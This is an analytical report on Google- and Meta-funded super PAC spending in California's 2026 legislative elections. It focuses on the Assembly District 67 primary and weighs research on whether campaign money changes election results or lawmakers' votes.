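| Paulo Morales (Republican) | 4,118 | 23,564 | 27,682 | 31.8% |
| Mark Pulido (Democrat) | 6,967 | 15,652 | 22,619 | 25.9% |
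| Ada Briceño (Democrat) | 3,321 | 17,006 | 20,327 | 23.3% |
| Ali Taj (Democrat) | 1,665 | 5,136 | 6,801 | 7.8% |
| Adrian Oscar Ayub (Republican) | 1,450 | 3,915 | 5,365 | 6.2% |
| Paul Gonzales (Democrat) | 725 | 3,648 | 4,373 | 5.0% |

Morales came first, having spent only about $25,000 by the time of the Voice of OC report. Four Democrats split 62% of the vote. Briceño would have advanced instead of Pulido if 1,147 people, or 1.3% of those who voted, had switched from him to her.

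Briceño could also have advanced to November alongside the other Democrat if the Republican vote had been more evenly divided. The two Republicans, Morales and Ayub, received 33,047 votes between them. If about 7,400 of Morales's voters had chosen Ayub, Morales would have finished third. Ayub was a weak candidate who had reported raising less than $1,000. That weakness helped the outside groups that wanted Briceño out of the race, whether or not they had expected it.

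Briceño beat Pulido by 1,354 votes in Orange County, where she had led the party. Pulido won the race because he beat her by 3,646 votes in the smaller Los Angeles County part of the district, which includes Cerritos. This geography suggests his local reputation helped him, but the advertising also ran across the district, and the vote totals cannot show how much each contributed.

#### Pulido's union support and his silence

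Pulido also had union support, although most accounts present the contest as business against labor. SomaliScan's *Mark Pulido For Assembly 2026* lists $45,600 in contributions to his campaign in June 2025 from three construction laborers' organizations and a pipe trades local. A contribution is not an endorsement, but a union that gives $11,000 or more to a candidate in a contested race is clearly helping him. The laborers' international union also made a small contribution to Airbnb's committee supporting him.

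Construction unions and hotel unions often want different things from the Legislature, because a new project creates construction work but may bring in a non-union hotel employer. They could therefore back rival Democrats without either being against organized labor. The support for Pulido began about nine months before the outside advertising, so the technology money cannot have prompted it.

More surprisingly, the same records show that Josh Lowenthal, the Assembly member who wrote the browser privacy law and said the industry's election money scared him, gave Pulido $5,900 from his campaign account on 30 June 2025. Attorney General Rob Bonta's campaign also gave to Pulido. Neither could have known which side Google and Meta's committee would take, but their support makes it hard to portray Pulido as a candidate the industry created.

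Briceño told Voice of OC that the companies were "obviously trying to buy our seat" and that her polling still showed her in the lead. Pulido didn't respond to Voice of OC before the primary or to Wolffe after the general election, so he hasn't publicly explained why these groups supported him or what he thinks about the AI bills that Google and Meta care about. His silence doesn't show that he agrees with the companies, since he had little to gain by raising technology when his backers' advertising avoided it.

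### A flop for governor and a success for the Legislature

The first reports called the primary a disaster for the technology industry. Politico published *Big Tech's big flop on primary night* on 3 June. A day later, Smith (2026) wrote in *Tech Bet Big on California — and Voters Shrugged* that one loser was already clear, although officials were still counting ballots. Both articles were responding mainly to the defeat of Matt Mahan, the mayor of San Jose, who conceded the governor's race minutes after the polls closed.

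Mahan's campaign raised more than $13 million, and independent committees spent more than $21 million to help him, according to the Phoenix Project. He won less than 4% of the vote. The combined $34 million was a large sum for making a candidate known, and more than California Leads and Grow California together spent between January and June. His supporters could still blame his late start, and his wife predicted that he would have been the leading Democrat if more voters had known his name.

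Ethan Agarwal, a technology entrepreneur who challenged Representative Ro Khanna in Silicon Valley, had raised more than $676,000 by mid-May but finished fourth, behind Khanna and two Republicans. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, told Greene that candidates with technology money still have to build a record and become known to voters.

News about the legislative races came more slowly. By 5 June, Pulido and Penaloza appeared to be advancing, and Politico reported that day on the industry's rare success further down the ballot. KQED's *Silicon Valley Spent Millions on California's Primaries with Mixed Results* concluded that most of the industry's preferred candidates had fallen short but that its super PACs had some notable wins. *Silicon Valley spent big in California's primary election* (Madden, 2026) reported that by 22 June the industry's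 advocates were citing legislative and local victories as evidence of momentum.

The apparent contradiction comes partly from treating "tech" as a single donor. Larsen helped fund a committee supporting Scott Wiener, who led the primary for Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress. Greene counts Wiener's lead among the industry's better results, but Wiener wrote SB 1047, the AI safety bill that Google and Meta both opposed, so it was hardly a victory for either company.

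California Leads should be judged on the legislative races, since it stayed out of the governor's race and Agarwal's campaign. By the Phoenix Project's count, eleven of the twelve legislative candidates that it or Grow California backed advanced, a clear success on that measure. Its candidates' results are also consistent with Kousser's explanation for Mahan's failure, because they were local officeholders who had their own records before any outside group promoted them.

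The count of eleven out of twelve overstates the two committees' success. Two candidates advance from every race, and a council member backed by a million dollars of advertising would have a good chance of advancing even against strong opponents. Pulido counts as a winner although he finished more than 5,000 votes behind Morales. Penaloza does too, although the committees' spending did not eliminate Lopez and he had to face her again with a larger electorate.

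## The November results and whether the money changed them

At least nine Democrats with support from technology companies or investors won seats in the Legislature on 3 November. *After Silicon Valley spending spree* (Wolffe, 2026) adds that almost all of the candidates favored by the new tech-backed super PACs won. The count of nine covers the whole industry, which spent at least $50 million on legislative races. California Leads supplied about a third of that money, and some of the nine may have received nothing from it.

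### California Leads' own record

After the election, Nathan Click said California Leads was proud that so many of its candidates were joining the Legislature, and that "we aren't taking our foot off the gas for 2028." He would not comment on the defeat of several Republicans the committee had also supported, according to *Silicon Valley PACs' $50M Investment in Legislative Moderates Paid Off* (Wolffe, 2026), San Jose Inside's version of the same article.

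| Candidate supported by California Leads | Race | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Pulido, Democrat | Assembly District 67, open seat | Won against a Republican |
| David Penaloza, Democrat | Assembly District 68, open seat | Lost to another Democrat, Jessie Lopez |
| Tony Strickland, Republican | State Senate, incumbent | Lost |
| Greg Wallis, Republican | Assembly, incumbent | Lost |
| Ed Musgrove, Republican | State Senate, San Diego | Lost |

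This table can't be used to calculate a win rate because it leaves out Andrae Gonzales and Esmeralda Soria, whom the committee also supported, and probably several winners who attracted less attention than the defeated Republicans. A full record would require the committee's 24-hour reports and the certified results, which the Secretary of State must issue by 11 December.

California Leads' support for the three Republicans doesn't fully fit its usual description as a group that helps moderate Democrats beat progressive ones. It also weakens one explanation for why Meta paid for a joint committee as well as its own, which is that Democrats would more readily accept help from a group that didn't back Republicans. Strickland and Wallis already held their seats, so the committee may have wanted to keep legislators it knew. Incumbents usually win, though Wallis first won his seat in 2022 by only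 85 votes.

Two of the November winners have a less certain connection to California Leads. Fresno city councilmember Annalisa Perea won an Assembly seat. *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that she had help from "a Meta-funded political action committee", which could mean California Leads, Meta California or another group. Scott Sakakihara of Union City, who won State Senate District 10, received $3.41 million from technology committees and investors in the primary alone. San Jose Inside takes that figure from The Truth About Tech Money, a website critical of the industry, and does not break it down by donor. Sakakihara eliminated two other Democrats in June, the consumer advocate Anne Kepner and the San Jose councilmember David Cohen.

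The elections also raised the number of Democratic votes a company needs to block a bill. Democrats gained eight Assembly seats, for a record 68 of 80, and two Senate seats, for 32 of 40. If every Republican opposes a bill, stopping it will take 28 Democrats in the new Assembly, up from 20, or 12 in the Senate, up from 10. The nine business-backed Democrats would not quite make up for that combined increase of ten, even if they all voted against a bill and none had replaced a member who would have done the same.

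### One dollar in eight

California Leads and Grow California together spent $41 million, or 30% of all independent expenditures on the year's legislative races. That implies a total of about $137 million. California Leads spent $17 million, about 12% of the total, and Grow California spent $24 million, about 18%.

| Election year | Spending on Assembly and Senate races |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $74.2 million |
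| 2024 | Nearly $100 million |
| 2026, to 29 October | More than $128 million |
| 2026, full year | About $137 million, implied by the 30% share |

The first three figures come from Johnson and Kimelman, who did not adjust them for inflation. If the two new committees had spent nothing and nobody else had changed plans, the 2026 total would have been about $96 million, slightly less than in 2024. By that calculation, they account for the entire increase over two years. That may overstate their effect, because unions and other business groups probably spent differently in response to them. The Chamber of Commerce, for instance, might have spent more in District 67 if Grow California had not spent so much there.

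A committee with 12% of the money can dominate a few races, but that share is too small to suggest that California Leads determined the overall makeup of the Legislature in a year when Democrats were gaining seats anyway.

### Why a high win rate proves little

Suppose a committee supports 20 candidates. Sixteen are in safe districts, and each has a 95% chance of winning with or without the committee's help. The other four are in even contests, and its advertising raises each candidate's chance from 50% to 70%, which would be a large effect.

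| Type of race | Candidates | Expected winners without the money | Expected winners with the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 16 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Even | 4 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| All | 20 | 17.2 | 18.0 |

The committee can truthfully say that 90% of its candidates won, but 86% would have won anyway. On average, it changed the result in less than one race. If it spent $1 million on each candidate, each seat it changed cost $25 million. A journalist could not tell from the list of winners alone whether the committee's advertising had any effect.

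KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* cites political analysts who say that tech-funded super PACs won in November mostly by supporting Democrats in safe Democratic districts. District 67 was one of them. Pulido had 62.8% of the vote on 5 November, with ballots still uncounted, according to Asian Journal News' *Mark Pulido wins Assembly seat spanning Los Angeles and Orange counties* (2026). That is almost the same as the 62.1% that the four Democrats in the June primary received between them. Ada Briceño would very likely have beaten the same Republican by a similar margin, so if the money changed who represents the district, it did so in June.

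The teachers' union CFT (2026) also endorsed Perea, so organized labor and a committee funded by Meta can both claim her victory. The California Democratic Party's *FINAL 2026 General Election Endorsements* (2026) lists Pulido, Penaloza, Sakakihara and Soria. Many Democratic voters look for the party's endorsement, so it may have helped these candidates more than another mailer.

The California Democratic Party's *Final RATIFIED 2026 Primary Election Consent Calendar* (2026) shows that Penaloza also had that endorsement before the primary, and that the party endorsed Briceño in the neighboring district. California Leads therefore sided with the party in one of these primaries and against it in the other. CFT endorsed both Penaloza and Lopez, and in Bakersfield it endorsed both Gonzales and a rival, Ana Palacio. These endorsements make it harder to argue that only the technology industry wanted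 the committee's candidates.

Selection can also make spending look less effective than it is. Donors often give more when a candidate they like is in trouble. If that candidate loses narrowly, the money appears to have failed, although it may have prevented a much heavier defeat. The support for Strickland and Wallis could be an example. Comparing what winners and losers spent therefore doesn't measure how many votes the money changed.

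### What research has found about campaign money

*Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending on Election Outcomes in the U.S. House* (Levitt, 1994) dealt with this problem by studying repeat elections between the same two candidates. Their talent and district stayed largely the same, so changes in the result were easier to connect to changes in spending. Levitt found that an extra $100,000, in 1990 dollars, gained a candidate less than a third of a percentage point. Earlier studies that compared different candidates had found effects about ten times as large for challengers.

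Experiments can remove the selection problem. Researchers choose at random which voters a campaign will contact, then compare them with voters it left alone. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 such experiments with nine new ones. Their best estimate of the effect on candidate choice in general elections was zero. Contact well before election day sometimes had an immediate effect, but it faded. Campaigns also had some success when they took great care to find persuadable voters and the opponent held an unusually unpopular position.

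This study is too limited to prove that campaign money is wasted, though people often cite it as proof. Most of the experiments tested visits, phone calls and mail, and there was little evidence on television or online advertising. More importantly for California Leads, Kalla and Broockman found persuasive effects in primaries and ballot measure campaigns. In a general election, a voter who knows nothing about either candidate can still rely on the party label, but the label doesn't help them choose between two Democrats.

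An experiment in Oregon tested the effect of political mail when voters had no party label to guide them. Rogers and Middleton (2015), in *Are Ballot Initiative Outcomes Influenced by the Campaigns of Independent Groups?*, studied a political committee's mail program on the state's 2008 ballot measures. They randomized the mail by precinct, and the experiment involved about 18% of Oregon's households. The mail changed how people voted more than whether they voted. The results suggested that two measures decided by margins within 2% and 5% would probably have gone the other way without any advocacy campaigns. The study covered ballot measures rather than candidates, but the committee's method was close to that of a super PAC in a legislative primary.

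Television has been harder to study. For *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), Gerber, Gimpel, Green and Shaw persuaded Texas Governor Rick Perry's 2006 reelection campaign to let them randomize where and when about $2 million of early advertising ran. Daily polling showed that the ads raised his support considerably, but most of the effect disappeared within about a week.

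That result makes timing important in California, where counties mail every voter a ballot about four weeks before the election. California Leads had spent almost all of its District 67 money by early May, when those ballots were going out. If its advertising worked as Perry's did, it could have influenced people who voted right away and had little effect on those who waited until 2 June. The effect of mailers that repeated a name over several weeks may have lasted longer, but the Texas experiment did not test mail.

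*The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw 2022) covered many more races, from president down to state treasurer, between 2000 and 2018. Its methods included comparing neighboring counties in different television markets, which saw different amounts of advertising. The effects were much larger in lesser-known contests than in presidential ones, and came mainly from persuasion. The study did not cover state legislative races, but these usually receive even less news coverage, so the pattern probably extends to them, at least where campaigns can afford video ads.

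Basic information can matter in a contest like this. For *Field Experiments Testing the Impact of Radio Advertisements on Electoral Competition*, Panagopoulos and Green (2008) ran nonpartisan radio ads naming the mayoral candidates in randomly chosen cities. The ads made the elections closer, apparently because they helped little-known challengers.

#### State elections after *Citizens United*

The 2010 ruling also ended bans on corporate or union election spending in about half the states. *The Business of American Democracy* (Klumpp, Mialon and Williams, 2016) compared changes in these states' legislative elections with changes in states that had no ban. Republicans' chances of winning a lower-house seat rose by about 4 percentage points more in the states that lost their bans, and by 10 or more in several of them. *After Citizens United* (Abdul-Razzak, Prato and Wolton, 2020) also found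 Republican gains.

This is the best evidence that outside money can alter who sits in a state legislature. It comes from the results of thousands of races, and the court's decision did not depend on which candidates were likely to win in a particular state. But 2010 was a Republican landslide, and the states with bans might have swung further for other reasons.

The finding is hard to apply to California Leads. California already allowed corporate spending before 2010, so it was one of the states used for comparison. Both studies also measured gains for one party over the other, while California Leads spent much of its money on contests between Democrats. Party labels should, if anything, make voters harder to sway, so an effect between parties makes an effect within a party more believable, but neither study estimated the effect within a party.

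### Could the money have decided District 67?

Research finds that campaign spending has the largest effects in conditions like those of the June primary. Voters had four Democrats to choose from, and the two main ones were little known outside their own cities and organizations. Nearly all the outside money was on Pulido's side. When both sides advertise heavily, their efforts may cancel out, but Briceño had far too little money to respond.

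She finished 2.6 percentage points behind Pulido in the 9 June count. The outside campaign as a whole decided the race if it increased his margin over her by more than that. Given the Oregon results, an effect of this size is quite plausible for a campaign that cost about $35 per registered voter.

California Leads is much less likely to have made the difference by itself. If we assume, for simplicity, that every dollar spent on Pulido's side had the same effect, then each group's share of the total effect equals its share of the spending. The last column shows how large the total effect must have been for Briceño to have finished ahead without that group's money.

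| Money taken away | Share of spending on Pulido's side | Total effect required |
|---|---|---|
| All outside groups | 100% | More than 2.6 points |
| Grow California | 45% | More than about 6 points |
| California Leads | 14% | More than about 19 points |

An effect of 19 points would be extraordinary. It would mean that Briceño would have beaten Pulido by more than 16 points if there had been no outside money. This isn't impossible, since her own polling put her solidly ahead of him before the advertising began, but a candidate's private poll is weak support for such a large claim.

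The assumption of equal effects could be wrong in either direction. Early advertising may be worth more because it introduces a candidate, and California Leads spent early. But a tenth mailer usually adds less than the first, so a campaign that loses one-seventh of its money should lose less than one-seventh of its effect. Grow California might also have replaced the missing money, since it more than doubled its spending in May. I think it's more likely than not that the combined spending put Pulido ahead of Briceño, but unlikely that the result depended on California Leads' share.

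Better unpublished evidence may exist. Campaign consultants sometimes leave a random set of households off a mailing list to test whether the mail works. If any of the groups did this in District 67, it may have a good estimate of its own effect, but no law requires it to publish that estimate. Independent polls from early April and late May would also have helped. Precinct results could still be useful if somebody obtained the mailing lists and compared precincts that received different amounts of mail, although consultants don't choose those precincts at random.

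#### The two races between Democrats

In Districts 12 and 68, the November races were each between two Democrats, so party affiliation could not decide the outcome as it did in District 67. The candidate backed by technology money lost in both districts.

Lopez appears to have trailed Penaloza narrowly in June, but she beat him in November. Their two races resemble Levitt's repeat contests, except that more people voted the second time, the other candidates were gone, and both sides had kept spending. Unlike Briceño, Lopez also had a well-funded committee, backed mostly by unions, that worked for her alone.

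In District 12, Jackie Elward beat Eric Lucan, although Grow California, a super PAC funded by two Silicon Valley billionaires, spent nearly $4 million backing him, KQED reports. California Leads is not known to have spent money there. The two losses show that millions of dollars could not guarantee a seat against a fellow Democrat with union support. The advertising may still have had an effect, because both candidates might have lost by more without it.

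### Voters' distrust of technology companies and billionaires

Wolffe contrasts the industry's success in legislative races with voters' broad distrust of AI and billionaires. Candidates and critics had tried hard to make the spending an issue. One TechEquity Action advertisement showed caricatures of Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Jeff Bezos carved into a mock Mount Rushmore.

In other November races, voters chose candidates well to the left of those California Leads preferred. Garza (2026) reports in *Not just Nithya Raman* that candidates backed by the Los Angeles chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America won seats on school boards, on city councils and in Congress. Matt Mahan, the industry's choice for governor, had already lost in June. California Leads stayed out of all these races, so the results aren't evidence that its methods failed, but they make it hard to argue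 that California voters were simply in a pro-business mood.

Part of the explanation is that most voters had no easy way to act on their distrust. A California ballot shows a candidate's name, party and occupation, but not who paid for the advertising. If a Democrat in District 67 learned in October that Google and Meta had helped Pulido, the only alternatives to voting for him were to vote for a Republican or skip the race. Many people who dislike technology companies presumably dislike the other party more. The swing against Republicans that removed Strickland and Wallis would also have helped Pulido, whatever voters thought of his backers.

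Voters in District 67 could choose another Democrat in June, but the advertising they saw from California Leads and Grow California avoided the subject of technology. A small label on a mailer naming Google and Meta was easy to miss among weeks of messages about housing and schools. Mahan's ties to the industry were much better known, partly because a campaign for governor attracts far more reporters.

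The District 12 race suggests that distrust matters more when voters know about the money and have another Democrat to support. Outside spending defined the race from early on, and Elward made it central to her campaign. A postal carrier who stopped her in Petaluma said he was proud to vote for her and that she had come to his union's meeting and rally. Elward told KQED that this was why billionaires should have "no say" in the race. But he supported her because of her work with his union, and the spending against her may have mattered less to him than to her campaign.

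## Whether the spending influences what lawmakers do

Google and Meta gain little from an election unless it changes how the Legislature treats them. Election spending could do this by replacing legislators with people who already agree with the donors, giving donors better access to the winners, or making other members afraid of becoming the next target. Each would leave different evidence. For example, supporting a candidate who is certain to win makes sense for a donor who wants access, but not for one who wants to change who holds the seat.

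### Replacing legislators with people who already agree

A committee can help elect a candidate who already shares its donors' views and then have no further contact with that person. The new legislator can vote as the donors would like and truthfully say that the money did not change any vote.

Shaudi Fulp, who runs Grow California, described a similar aim after the June primary, telling Madden that lasting change comes from "building a governing coalition that can deliver results over time." Fulp was not speaking for California Leads, but the two committees supported some of the same candidates.

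Business already had such a coalition in Sacramento. CalChamber's *Moderate Democrats Show Influence in Key Policy Areas* (2021) describes a week when the Assembly had 277 bills to consider. Democrats held supermajorities in both houses, and most insiders expected major new regulations and taxes to pass, but a group of moderate Democrats helped defeat or sideline several of the bills employers disliked most. CalChamber was praising its own allies, so it may exaggerate their role. Still, its account suggests that new moderates join an established bloc and that business could stop bills in the Legislature years before California Leads existed.

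How much a few new members matter depends on how close the votes are. A bill needs 41 votes to pass the Assembly. Suppose outside money replaced five progressive members with moderates, and none of the moderates supported AI bills that the progressives would have backed. The change would defeat only those bills that would otherwise have passed with 45 or fewer votes.

| Votes with the five progressives | Votes with the five moderates | Result |
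|---|---|---|
| 60 | 55 | Passes either way |
| 48 | 43 | Passes either way |
| 44 | 39 | Fails only with the moderates |

Only bills that would otherwise have received 41 to 45 votes would fail instead of passing. But bills go to committees first, where far fewer votes decide the outcome. In a committee of 15, a bill needs eight votes. If a bill had nine supporters there and opponents replaced two of them, it would stop in committee and the other 65 Assembly members would never vote on it.

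Research on Congress somewhat supports the idea that electing a different legislator works better than pressuring the current one. In *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?* (2004), Lee, Moretti and Butler studied close elections to the US House. A party that barely wins a seat usually enters the next election with an incumbent's advantage. If electoral pressure changed how members vote, that advantage should have pulled whoever won next toward the stronger party's positions. The economists found almost no such movement, and voting records depended mostly on who won. But they compared Democrats with Republicans, who differ far more than two California Democrats usually do.

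*Quid Pro Quo?* (Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch, 2020) compared companies whose favored candidates narrowly won with companies whose candidates narrowly lost, in races for Congress, governor and state legislatures. It found no evidence that the companies with winning candidates benefited financially. This counts against the idea that companies reliably profit from helping a candidate win, but less so for a company as large as Google, because one Assembly member could weaken a bill that Google disliked without any visible effect on the company's value.

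The spending's effect in District 67 depends on how Pulido's votes differ from those Briceño would have cast. Briceño called for regulating AI, while the Phoenix Project's account of Pulido's campaign contains no position on AI. If Pulido votes for the AI bills that Briceño would have supported, having him in the seat instead of her won't have helped Google and Meta on AI. They might still benefit from his votes on taxes or employment law.

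### Access to the winners

Legislators may be quicker to return calls from people who helped elect them. A company lobbyist who gets a meeting can explain why a definition in a bill is unworkable and hand over a proposed amendment. This could change the bill even if the legislator always intended to vote for it.

Kalla and Broockman tested part of this question in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A political organization asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. Each request described them, at random, as either donors or just constituents. Senior officials were three to four times more likely to make themselves available when the request mentioned donations. Because the description was assigned at random, it almost certainly caused the difference.

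The experiment measured meetings, and nobody knows whether those meetings changed any votes. It also involved ordinary donors who had no other way to get a meeting. Google and Meta have had lobbyists in Sacramento for years, and *‘Woke up the sleeping giant’* reports that their hires include a former member of Governor Jerry Brown's cabinet. Most legislators would probably meet either company without California Leads, so the committee's spending may have bought more goodwill than access.

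#### Contributions and votes

*Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), by Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, reviewed nearly 40 studies of whether campaign contributions affect how members of Congress vote. In about three-quarters of the results, contributions had no statistically significant effect or appeared to make lawmakers less likely to vote as donors wanted. The paper's own analysis attributed votes almost entirely to legislators' beliefs, parties and voters. Donors tend to give to politicians who already agree with them, so a simple comparison of contributions and votes can make it look as if the money caused the agreement.

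Other researchers have found that contributions do influence some votes. Roscoe and Jenkins (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Campaign Contributions' Impact on Roll Call Voting*, concluded that contributions affected about a third of the votes studied. Stratmann (2002), in *Can Special Interests Buy Congressional Votes?*, compared how the same House members voted in 1991 and 1998 on repealing restrictions that separated commercial from investment banking. Members who received more from banking interests the second time were more likely to have moved toward the banks' position. An extra $10,000 raised the chance of a favorable vote by about 8 percentage points.

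Banking rules are technical and few voters follow them, so contributions may have more effect on them than on subjects lawmakers know their constituents are watching. If the same holds in California, Google and Meta would have a better chance of influencing the wording of an opt-out rule for browsers than a vote on chatbots that endanger children.

These studies may not apply to California Leads because they examined contributions made directly to candidates and limited by law. The committee spent more than $1.25 million supporting Pulido, over 200 times what either company could give his campaign for one election. The studies also relied on recorded votes, which don't show when a bill dies in committee without a recorded vote or when its author accepts an amendment to avoid a fight.

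#### The companies' other channels

Google and Meta had several other ways to seek influence in Sacramento. The table uses figures for 2025 from CalMatters.

| Channel | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|
| California Leads | $5 million | $5 million |
| Meta California | $20 million | None |
| Lobbying state officials | At least $4.6 million | More than $3.5 million |
| Payments to nonprofits at officials' request | $1,245,000, in 34 payments | $10,000, in one payment |

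Google's gift to California Leads was over 40% larger than its lobbying spending that year, while Meta's was only slightly larger. Companies pay lobbyists to argue about particular bills while the Legislature is considering them, but a gift to an election committee can affect which lawmakers hear those arguments for years.

The last row covers "behested payments", which a company makes to a charity or other organization because an official asked. California doesn't limit their size, but officials must report payments once they reach $5,000 from one source in a year. Meta's averaged about $37,000 and came at the request of Newsom and legislators from both parties. These payments may do good. The official doesn't get the money, but may get public credit for helping a local cause and may remember which company paid.

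Newsom's spokesperson, Izzy Gardon, said the payments "do not influence the governor or any state decision-making." Google made its one payment in June 2025 at the request of Senator Scott Wiener, who was then working on SB 53, the AI safety bill that became law a few months later. Wiener did not abandon the bill, but that doesn't show whether the payment made him more willing to listen to Google about the details.

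*Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini, Fisman and Trebbi, 2020) found signs that companies do use charity this way. The foundations of large American corporations gave more to charities in a member of Congress's district when that member joined a committee important to the company. The economists estimated that politics motivated about 6.3% of corporate charitable giving. Their data can't show which of Meta's 34 payments, if any, had a political motive.

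#### Money for likely winners

Donations from Ron Conway, whose venture capital firm also helped fund California Leads, are a clearer example of spending that seems meant to gain access. Mission Local (2026) reports that Conway and several relatives gave Xavier Becerra more than $235,000 after the June primary, when Becerra looked likely to become governor. The political strategist Rich Robinson summed up Silicon Valley's move toward Becerra as "Get on the train now." Donations to a clear favorite are unlikely to change the result, so the donors more plausibly wanted goodwill. Becerra still demanded strict AI safety rules after he won.

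The timing of California Leads' spending suggests more than one motive. The committee spent about $8.2 million after June. Any of that money that went to Democrats facing Republicans in safe seats could win gratitude but was unlikely to change the result. Some of it could also have improved the record the committee could show future donors. But California Leads also supported candidates at real risk of losing, including two Republican incumbents who lost, and a donor who only wanted access would have avoided them.

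Researchers could test the effect of access by comparing members California Leads helped with similar Democrats it ignored. If both groups supported the same AI bills and accepted the same amendments, the committee probably gained little from the goodwill of the members it helped. Outsiders will struggle to observe lobbyists' meetings with legislators, because California's lobbying reports list payments and bills but not which legislators the lobbyists met.

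### Deterring members who fear being next

A committee that spends heavily against one candidate could also influence legislators in districts where it spent nothing. Those who see what happened may drop a bill, soften it or let a colleague take the lead.

Josh Lowenthal, the Assembly member who wrote the browser privacy law, gave the most direct evidence of fear. He told children's safety advocates at an event they hosted that "the alarm bells should be on for all of us." *‘Woke up the sleeping giant’* also describes anxiety in Sacramento over whom the new committees might target. Catherine Bracy, the founder of TechEquity, a nonprofit that favors regulating AI, told CalMatters that the money has a "chilling effect" even on legislators who may never face it, because "they see that war chest" and worry about a future election.

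Lowenthal spoke of his own fears, but he did not say that he or anyone else had changed a vote. He later helped write the 2026 law that lets courts penalize social media companies for harming children. Bracy described what she thinks other people feel, and her organization campaigns against the companies. Neither named a bill that a member had dropped because of fear.

#### The campaign against Katie Porter

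People who fear this kind of spending often point to Katie Porter, a progressive member of Congress who ran for the US Senate in 2024. A super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry spent $10 million on ads against her in the March primary. The ads attacked her over campaign donations and did not mention cryptocurrency. Porter finished third and did not reach the general election.

Porter finished about 16 percentage points behind the second-place candidate, so the advertising probably did not decide the outcome. Adam Schiff, her main Democratic rival, also helped keep her out of the top two by running ads that raised the profile of the leading Republican. But politicians could still see that the industry would spend $10 million against someone it considered hostile.

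Two months later, 71 House Democrats joined Republicans in passing a bill that the crypto industry wanted. The vote alone doesn't establish whether they acted out of fear or whether many of them already liked the bill or wanted the industry's support.

KQED reported that Chris Larsen gave $50,000 in the same year to a committee working to unseat Dean Preston, the only Democratic Socialist on San Francisco's governing board. Preston, who lost, complained that the campaign had focused more on attacking him than on promoting an alternative. Unlike Porter, he lost an office he already held, so his defeat is a more direct warning to incumbents. But a city district is much smaller than an Assembly district, and other donors also opposed him.

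#### Influence that leaves no record

In Chamon and Kaplan's model (*The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, 2013), an interest group offers to support politicians who cooperate and threatens to support the opponents of those who don't. If the threat works, the group never has to spend money on the opponent. Publicly recorded contributions may therefore understate the group's influence.

It is a serious possibility that the threat of spending alone influences lawmakers, but people could easily believe this without evidence. Supporters of the theory could treat heavy spending as a sign of the committee's power and no spending as a sign that its threats are working. They should name in advance which legislators they expect to behave differently.

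Cost limits the threat. Grow California spent $4.1 million in the District 67 primary, and at that price California Leads' entire $17 million would pay for about four such campaigns. The Legislature now has 100 Democrats, and most of them have little to fear from one committee. Those who write prominent technology bills could reasonably feel more exposed, and discouraging a few of them might be enough to keep some proposals from being introduced.

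Yet the most prominent attacks were on Briceño, Jessie Lopez and Jackie Elward, who were running for open seats and had written no state AI laws to be punished for. California Leads itself seems to have relied mainly on positive advertising. Neither committee produced a well-known example of an incumbent losing an Assembly or Senate seat over an AI bill. Elward's victory may even have reassured some members. She led Eric Lucan by 56.2% to 43.7% in KQED's *Alameda County Results* (2026), despite Grow California's spending on his behalf.

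Lawmakers did not seem to retreat after the June primary either. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, list proposals covering employers, advertisers, large online platforms and AI developers, among others. The three lawyers expected the number of bills and their unusual provisions to keep California at the forefront of US AI regulation, even if Newsom vetoed some. In October, shortly before the election, legislators questioned AI executives and pressed for more protections at a hearing covered by Leathley (2026) in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*.

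These examples are imperfect evidence against deterrence. Many of the important votes were in August, when incumbents already knew their November opponents. A committee could still spend against them, but it could no longer recruit a friendlier Democrat to run. Fear of such spending may have more effect in 2027, when members start thinking about the 2028 primary.

Term limits could help researchers test whether the spending deters lawmakers. Legislators about to complete twelve years in office can't run for the Legislature again, so threats about the next legislative election should affect them less. If deterrence is working, members who can run again should become more cautious about AI bills than similar colleagues who can't. Some departing members want other offices and may still worry about wealthy opponents, so the comparison would need to account for their plans.

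### The charge of buying the Legislature

In her CalMatters commentary, Crystal Zermeño of California Common Good accuses the billionaires behind the committees of wanting a "handpicked California Legislature." Jeremy Mack, who directs the Phoenix Project, argues that companies find it cheaper to "buy out the politicians" than to fight hostile ones later. Sean McMorris of Common Cause California, a group that campaigns for open government, says wealthy interests buy some influence even when their candidates lose.

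Critics charge that companies facing new rules are paying to help choose the people who will write them. The companies can do this in primaries, where a few thousand votes may decide who represents half a million people. The advertising discusses housing and schools, so voters can't easily weigh the donors' interest in AI. Other politicians see the political consequences of opposing the industry. The charge doesn't depend on bribery, and critics object partly because all of this can be legal.

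The best academic evidence that independent spending can influence policy comes from *Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy* (Gilens, Patterson and Haines, 2021). States that lost their bans on corporate spending after *Citizens United* adopted policies friendlier to companies than expected from other states' experience. Policies that had little to do with corporate interests showed no such change. The study could not determine how much of the effect came from new legislators, better access to lawmakers or lawmakers' fear of being targeted. California allowed this spending before *Citizens United*, so the result doesn't measure what Google and Meta achieved there.

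The word "buy" is still too strong. The Legislature passed some of the country's toughest technology laws in the same year that Google and Meta's committee was spending millions, which shows that the companies had not gained control of the Legislature by August 2026. The committee's winning candidates had not yet taken office, so the laws are not evidence of how those candidates will vote.

#### The industry's reply

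Technology companies argue that they are advocating for themselves like any other interest group, according to Johnson and Kimelman. As a legal matter, this is correct. Oil companies, real estate agents and unions may all fund independent advertising, and each hopes to elect people who will listen.

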